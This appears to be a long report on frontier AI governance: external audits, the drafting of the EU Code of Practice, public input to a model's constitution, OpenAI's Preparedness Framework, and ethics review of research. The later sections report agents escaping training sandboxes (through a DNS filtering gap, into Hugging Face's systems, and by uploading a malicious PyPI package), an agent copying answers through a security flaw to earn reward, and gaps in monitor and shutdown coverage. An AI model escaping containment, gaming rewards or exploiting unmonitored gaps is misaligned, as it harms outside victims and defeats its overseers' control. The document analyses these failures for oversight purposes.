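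The 4% figure probably understates what auditors do, since most of them shared no documents, often because of confidentiality agreements. But 15 of 43 auditors said they lacked the access they needed to people who used the system or would encounter it, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. An internal audit lead at a social media company remembered design workshops that produced many sticky notes and a few product tweaks, but had never seen the ideas change the model or its code. The survey predates ChatGPT, and most of the answers came from the United States and Europe, so practice at frontier developers today may differ.

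### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council to advise it on AI. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, all chosen by the company. They included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. Google did not say in the announcement which internal documents the members would see, and it did not commit to following their advice or replying to it.

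The council collapsed over its membership before it could advise on anything. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reports that employees wanted Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on immigrants and on gay and transgender people. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed their petition, according to Common Dreams (2019). MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* adds that the drone executive was also contentious because thousands of employees had earlier protested Google's work on military drones. The economist Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

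Employees without a seat on the council therefore changed more than its members did, presumably because Google needed their work. A council meant to offer diverse perspectives has a reason to include conservatives, but the petitioners thought James's views were hostile to people whom AI might harm. Google had picked every member itself, so it could not point to an agreed procedure when people objected. Letting outside organisations nominate some members would have given it a better answer, though probably not one that satisfied everybody.

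### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with parts of the AI Act. Far more people took part in drafting it than Google had invited. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the European Commission's AI Office first intended to draft it in private and opened the process after public and political pressure.

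Eligible organisations and individuals could join the drafting process for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice if they signed up by 25 August 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, who led four working groups and wrote the drafts. Participants could read and comment on each draft, but the experts decided what to change. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

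Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this arrangement favoured large companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports their finding that model developers, including 15 US companies, had dedicated workshops with the working-group chairs, while other participants could do little in their own workshops except upvote questions and comments with emojis. A European Commission spokesperson replied that everybody had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own note on the third draft, which lists "Provider Workshops" separately from the working groups.

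Industry had the opposite complaint. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* says that developers of general-purpose models were only about 4% of participants, although they would have to follow the Code. It warns that other participants might "hijack the process". Thirteen experts wrote the text and participants did not vote on it, so time with those experts mattered more than how many participants a group had.

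Some people who were included in the process could not make much use of it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised its openness but found the drafting too fast and too technical to follow easily. Companies can pay staff to read each draft, but small charities usually cannot. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act, where academics and civil society may join but industry supplies most of the members.

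Campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleges that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process.

The Code's text seems to have moved towards what industry wanted. Google says in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version comes closer than the first to supporting Europe's economic goals, although it still worries that the Code will slow AI down. This doesn't show whose comments caused the change, but developers had leverage that charities lacked, because they could refuse to sign, as Meta did.

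### Public input to a model's rules

Anthropic trained its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles for judging which of two answers is better. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the principles for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the public wrote them instead of the company.

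The 1,002 participants were US adults, recruited through a survey company to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The sample could not be balanced by race because the survey company did not track it. It also excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and anyone who had voted on 30 could add new ones. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

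To choose among these, they used software that sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement received a score for agreement across the groups:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose, hypothetically, that group A contains 70% of the participants and 90% of it agrees with a statement, while only 50% of group B does. Overall agreement is 78%, but the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723, so this one would fail. Either group could therefore block a statement if fewer than about 72% of its members agreed with it.

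*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But it does not protect a minority that is too small, or too divided in its other opinions, to form a group of its own.

The researchers also made many of the decisions. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was sensible for a chatbot in 2023, but for an AI agent that can send email, the same omission would be a substantive choice that participants might want a say in.

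Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

The two models performed about equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for Anthropic's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and rated Anthropic's model slightly better on harmlessness, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The public model showed less bias in all nine areas of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

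The lower bias is encouraging, but it was measured on test questions, so it doesn't show that fewer people were harmed. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they didn't ask the public what the model should do when two principles conflict, which is often the hard part.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this experiment to their constitution. In August 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and changed some of its published rules where respondents' views differed from them. Both companies decided for themselves what to adopt. The changes are modest, but they are among the clearer cases of public input altering a developer's rules.

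### Outside researchers and safe harbours

Some useful testing comes from independent researchers whom developers never invited. They test products already on sale, usually with no more access than a customer has, and often break the terms of service by doing so. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Such suspensions may lead other researchers to choose less sensitive topics.

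Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account it had wrongly closed. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

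At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether researchers had acted in good faith, which gave researchers little protection against a company that disliked their findings. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or that an independent party review appeals.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain the protection by claiming to be researchers, because it would depend on how people behaved and would not cover crimes. This is persuasive for most research, but less so for tests that might produce instructions for a biological weapon, because the instructions would already exist by the time anyone reviewed the test. Approval in advance makes more sense for those tests, even if it slows the work.

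Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection for such research. But OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. This is direct evidence that outsiders changed a developer's policy, although Longpre and colleagues say the exact scope remained unclear. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protections, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

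Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said his procedure was basically to write a paper and put it online. A flaw in one model may affect every company that builds on it, and nobody had settled whom researchers should tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for coordinated disclosure that includes a way to resolve disputes over whether something is a flaw.

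In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs security-testing programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It applies only to systems the adopting organisation owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. A bank could therefore authorise tests of its own chatbot but not of a model it rents from a frontier developer. A safe harbour protects people who report a flaw, but it does not oblige the company to fix it.

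### Which harms count

Existing legal protections also influence which harms researchers study. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the same workshop that the law covers security testing but needs to explicitly cover testing for problems such as bias, discrimination and toxic output. Researchers who test whether data can be stolen from a system may therefore have more legal protection than those who test whether it treats people unfairly.

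The wider dispute is whether audits of frontier AI should concentrate on catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, or on harms that users and workers already suffer. Those who put catastrophes first argue that a society cannot learn from an event it does not survive, and that the people who would be harmed cannot complain in advance. Others reply that present harms are certain and countable, and that the people who suffer them rarely take part in setting developers' priorities. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the harms that affect people most.

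The same dispute came up during the drafting of the EU Code. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) rejected the idea that model developers could leave some risks to the companies that build products on their models. It argued that the AI Act requires developers to assess every systemic risk, even if another company also has a legal duty to deal with it.

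A common scale for ranking harms might help. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends the United Nations' criteria for business and human rights, which rank a harm by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. An engineered pandemic is very severe by all three criteria. A wrongly refused loan affects one person, and the bank can reverse it. A suicide encouraged by a chatbot also affects few people but is irreversible.

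These criteria measure severity, but much of the disagreement is about probability. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. If its chance this year is one in 1,000, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but if the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is ten. A present harm that kills 500 people a year would outrank the catastrophe only in the second case. Neither consultation nor any current safety test can estimate the probability precisely enough to tell which case applies.

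Incident records and staff interviews can reveal both kinds of harm, so auditors do not always have to choose between them. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover emotional dependence as well as misuse. But a virologist cannot judge a hiring tool, so a limited budget still forces a choice about which experts to consult. If only the developer and its auditors make that choice, they will probably favour experts on the harms they already know how to test.

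### Approval without power, or delay and capture

Critics of consultation say it lends approval to decisions that participants could not change. An organisation can advertise how many people it heard without showing that any of them influenced its decisions. People who have no vote can protest by leaving, but they then lose whatever influence they had. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 from the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed forum, complaining that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there.

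Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argue that consultation carried out to satisfy a regulator may lose its connection to the decisions that matter, and that people speak less freely when they know others will scrutinise a record of the meeting for years. But they also say that a risk process must allow "getting to no", meaning that a company might abandon the product, which concedes much of what the critics want. Companies could protect candour and still answer objections by publishing anonymous summaries with a reply to each main point.

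Broad participation can be slow. The EU Code was published more than nine months after its first meeting and about ten weeks after its original deadline. That is tolerable for rules that should last for years, but a developer deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model cannot wait nine months.

Capture is harder to prevent because open invitations favour organisations with paid staff. Random selection, which Anthropic's experiment approximated, keeps lobbyists out but reaches few members of small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about ten of 1,002 participants. Developers could use random samples for general questions about a model's behaviour, and recruit and pay affected people when a product is likely to harm a particular group.

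Urgent decisions need a smaller body. A developer could appoint a standing panel in advance, with some members nominated by outside groups, and brief it in confidence before a risky release. If the panel could delay the release for a few days and demand a written answer to its objections, its members would have more power than most of the thousand people who helped with the EU Code.

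## Reviews and sign-offs inside AI companies

A developer's own staff decide whether to continue training a model, let employees use it or release it, often before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Outsiders can only advise. Developers manage these decisions with safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing severe risks and responding when those risks reach set thresholds. METR first proposed the idea. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes its core: a company sets thresholds in advance, commits to particular protections at each one, and is prepared to pause if those protections aren't in place.

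### How a model gets approved at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well as before release for Critical models, even those it never plans to release.

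Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests, such as trials with human experts.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which protections are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI notes that this pair of reports parallels Anthropic's framework.

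| Step at OpenAI | Who can stop or delay the model | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the framework applies | Advisory group, in doubtful cases | Chief executive or delegate |
| Comparing test results with thresholds | Advisory group, by finding a threshold crossed or asking for deeper tests | Chief executive or delegate |
| Reviewing the safeguards | Advisory group, by recommending changes before release | Chief executive or delegate |
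| Signing off the release | Chief executive or delegate | The board, which can reverse the decision |
| Monitoring a training run | Safety, security and research teams, after a serious alert | Chief executive or delegate |
| Monitoring after release | Incident response teams | Chief executive or delegate |

The framework states that the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can decide without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and the members serve one-year terms. A member who often recommended delay might not be reappointed.

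Giving one person the decision makes it clear who is responsible, and means a divided panel can't hold up an urgent fix. OpenAI also promises to document the panel's decisions and reasoning, so if the chief executive ignores a warning, there should be a record that they received it. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and launch dates, and will feel the effects of a delay sooner than those of a small risk.

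Only the board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so a release goes ahead unless the directors intervene. They need to hear about a disagreement early enough to act on it, and they may have to hear about it from the person whose decision is in question.

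A second team can look for holes in the case for release, as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team did for the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. At OpenAI, the advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. A written objection from colleagues is harder to ignore than a doubt somebody mentions in a meeting, and an outsider can check later whether anyone answered it. The second team still works for the company, so its review guards against careless reasoning more than against managers who are determined to go ahead.

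OpenAI has a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European requirements. It covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. OpenAI may not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk without further protections. If the risk is acceptable, the company must document why and include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to attach similar conditions to their findings. OpenAI must also consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

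### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries use them. Unlike a test report, which can leave readers to work out what the results imply, a safety case states the assumptions behind its conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge each one.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

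An incident eight days before that announcement shows how a safety case can fail. On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

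The first assumption was false and the second was true. Writing them down gave reviewers a specific claim to test before the run and showed afterwards which part of the argument had failed, but it did not prevent the escape.

Safety cases often rely on several layers of protection, and it is easy to overestimate what they achieve together. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents escape their sandbox in 1% of runs and that monitors miss 10% of escapes. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then

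0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one run in 1,000. This is correct only if monitors miss 10% of the escapes that actually happen. OpenAI's reasoning monitors, for example, did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If nothing else would notice an escape there, the chance of an unnoticed one is the full 1%, ten times the calculated figure. A reviewer should therefore ask where each protection is switched off as well as how often it fails.

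### Risk owners, overseers and internal auditors

Large companies often divide the work of managing risk among three groups. The first group does the risky work and is responsible for the risk. At an AI developer, these are the researchers who train the model and the product managers who want to launch it. The second group sets limits and checks that the first respects them, as OpenAI's safety teams do. The third, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board, so the managers it criticises do not control what the directors hear.

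In the September incident, for example, the researchers were responsible for keeping the agent off the internet, and the monitoring staff were responsible for noticing if it got there. An internal auditor would have asked beforehand whether anyone had tested the emergency shutdown, and would have told the board if nobody had.

OpenAI's two frameworks provide for security audits and legal compliance reviews, but neither describes an internal audit unit that tells the board whether the release process works. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covers company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

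The paper first considers what such a unit should examine. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems check whether access controls, logs and incident response work in practice. These controls change more slowly than models, and auditors with ordinary IT and security skills can do much of the work. Governance audits look at who can approve a release, raise an alarm or override a decision. They are the cheapest, and their findings stay current the longest.

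Gomez and colleagues think combining all three gives the most resilient assurance, at the highest total cost. If a company had to start with one, the events of 2026 suggest it should be the surrounding systems. The escapes at OpenAI went through a shared software service and a badly filtered network. An experienced security auditor could examine both without knowing much about training models.

A company can hire its own auditors, outsource its audits, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Using in-house auditors exposes fewer secrets, but they may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement because the chief audit executive can give specialists different levels of access. It seems particularly suitable for AI, since a company may need a virologist for only two weeks a year.

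Internal auditors' access could range from organisation charts and policies to incident records, interviews, source code and live monitoring systems. Technical access gives them better evidence but raises the risk of leaks. The paper's remedies include tiered access, clean rooms and time limits, much like those for outside auditors.

Audits can range from yearly to continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would usually come after three more releases. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. Reviewing the board's powers once a year is probably enough, but a year is far too long to wait before checking whether the monitors cover a new training environment.

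An auditor's independence depends mostly on whom they report to. In one arrangement, the chief audit executive proposes an audit plan, and the board approves it and receives the results. The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them decide who does the work. Gomez and colleagues warn that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If the directors always defer to the founder, the auditor has no one else to report problems to.

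#### Channels for staff concerns

Staff may know about a problem months before an auditor arrives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation, and the company promises to track and investigate reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This right is valuable because an engineer can't object to a decision without knowing what the group advised.

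The framework doesn't specify who investigates complaints. That is a serious gap if the complaint is that the chief executive wrongly overruled the advisory group, since an investigator who reports to the chief executive could hardly be neutral. It would be better for such complaints to go directly to the board's safety committee.

OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the advisory group settles any disagreements. This makes it harder for one manager to hide an embarrassing incident, but insiders still make the final decision.

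### What the checks caught and missed in 2026

OpenAI's threshold tests worked as intended at least once. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

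The checks had done much worse in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The *Preparedness Framework* had already warned in April 2025 that a model able to hack and to act on its own for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring. But most of the framework's reviews take place before deployment, and the research prototype mainly responsible was never due for such a review.

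Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and that some were rewarded for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it used a security flaw to reach the original and copied the answer. It got credit for completing the task, so an internal reviewer who looked only at the model's scores would have seen a success. OpenAI concluded that its training may have reinforced the behaviour that led to the break-in.

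#### The pauses

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then decided which work could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. As of 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

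OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which a company in a race would be tempted to cut back on.

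Under the new rules, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible rule because nobody has to prove that the danger is real before pausing the activity.

The September escape tested these arrangements about a month later. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have stopped the run but failed. If the alert was in the most serious category, the teams also missed their own deadline by about two hours.

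OpenAI had given emergency practice a lower priority the year before. According to the change log of its 2025 framework, the company was moving from safety drills towards continuous attacks on its own safeguards. These attacks can test whether a model can get out, but a drill in which staff tried to stop a live run might have revealed that the shutdown didn't work.

After the escape, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and blocked the gap at two independent layers. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, adds that OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more alignment measures, even though the old run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) points out that the improvements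 made after July were not enough. They helped with detection, but containment failed, and then the shutdown failed too.

#### The November controls

On 18 November, OpenAI published its revised system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The fullest account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The advisory group may examine the decision, and the board's committee oversees the process.

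During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they call security staff and the system automatically stops the job.

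A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and if Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule gives the order. In September, the model was able to continue for hours after the monitors detected it, so the automatic trigger is probably a bigger improvement than the speed of the switch.

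OpenAI's checks change when its employees start using a model for ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily it can be monitored, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. An automatic reviewer examines risky actions by the programming agent Codex. OpenAI runs more tests before public release, including outside testing for its most capable models, and investigates misuse across accounts after release.

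These controls address the failures of July and September fairly directly. They are too recent for anyone to know how well they will work against a different kind of failure.

#### Incidents found afterwards

Anthropic found the three escapes from its own cybersecurity tests by going back over more than 141,000 past test runs, according to 北京商报. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library that programmers worldwide install from. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

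The search was useful because the victims might otherwise never have known, but it came after the damage. It also shows why a lack of complaints from outsiders is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

OpenAI, too, has reported incidents beyond the two escapes. In one, a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics site to collect data. By mid-October the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nobody can calculate from this number what share of incidents the company's checks catch, because it excludes those that neither monitors nor staff noticed. A rising count might mean that agents are behaving worse or that the company is looking harder for incidents.

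#### What departing staff say

Some former employees think the procedures matter less than the culture around them. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connects OpenAI's greater caution in September with resignations and public warnings from former researchers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

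The pauses at least partly support OpenAI's reply, because they were expensive and the company published its reasons for them. But both large pauses followed an escape, so they are better evidence that OpenAI reacts to visible failures than that it listens to warnings. An internal auditor could check Robinson's criticism by counting how often the advisory group or safety staff asked for more time and how often they got it. Outsiders mostly can't, because the requests that management turned down are in internal documents.

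### When a company can rewrite its own rules

AI companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. The first version had set a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the dangers of persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

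thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The objection is a good one. Society also has to prepare for pandemics, and OpenAI still tracks biological risk. But OpenAI's position is defensible if persuasion mostly does harm through long campaigns, which a company can watch for after release more easily than it can predict them in a laboratory.

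Outside rules then partly reversed the change. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law, lists "harmful manipulation" among its main risks. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. But OpenAI can't remove the subject from that document as freely as it removed persuasion from its own framework.

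A company can also relax a rule without changing its wording, if the wording is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough to show that the safeguards against misuse work. The advisory group has to use its judgement in such cases, so its members can reach a convenient answer without breaking any rule.

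Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. This makes some sense for one competitor and one kind of misuse. But when two companies offer a dangerous ability, criminals have two chances to find a weak point, and a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of whether the extra risk is small. Requiring only that safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's is also a weak limit, because the least careful developer would then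 determine how far everyone else may lower theirs.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. The framework's hardest test so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company paused much of the work but let some training and evaluation continue under stricter security. It did not say in its August statement whether that security met the Critical standard.

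Eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the revision came as models approached the framework's top threshold. OpenAI said it needed rules that covered training as well as deployment and were better suited to future models. Events in July had shown that it did, and most of the changes it had already made were stricter. But the company was rewriting its most demanding rule just as that rule began to apply, and outsiders could not independently check that the new version would be as strict.

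Companies know that pausing alone would hurt them commercially. Siddiqui describes a September staff meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement might be hard to reach. A joint pause would remove much of the commercial penalty for caution. Without one, each company has a reason to interpret its own thresholds leniently whenever a competitor is close behind.

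OpenAI sends material updates to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and it must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. It could still release a model under a weaker rule before the public learns of the change. A stricter policy would apply relaxed rules only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that nobody could change a threshold to suit a model that had just crossed it.

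## Evidence from ethics review of machine-learning research

Company safety frameworks are too new to have much of a record, but reviews of machine-learning research go back further. Since 2019, a university, several conferences and one AI company have tried making researchers consider possible harms before they receive funding, publish a paper or release a model. There is some evidence of how the researchers responded.

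### The gap in ordinary ethics boards

American universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve a study before researchers can collect data from people. They grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. They are meant to protect the people being studied. A team that trains a face-recognition system on existing photographs may have no human subjects in this sense, even if a government later uses the system to track down dissidents.

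US rules also tell review boards that they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (quoted in Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues 2021, *ESR*). This is partly sensible, because a board that could refuse a study over what somebody might one day do with the results could refuse almost any study. But the rule left most AI research without any review of its effects on society.

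### Stanford's condition on grants

Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford to fill this gap. Applicants for a grant from one of the university's AI funding programmes had to describe their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers also required applicants to explain how the project's design would address it.

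The funder first selected proposals on merit. At least two academics, including one from the applicant's broad field and one from outside it, then read each proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern and sent some back for a written response. The funder kept the final say but released no money until the review was finished.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project, though at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

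One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel noticed that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The researchers promised to test the system with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity. A team designing a stress sensor for workplaces made a weaker promise. When the panel asked how it would stop oppressive employers from misusing the sensor, the team eventually agreed to explain the privacy features in its papers.

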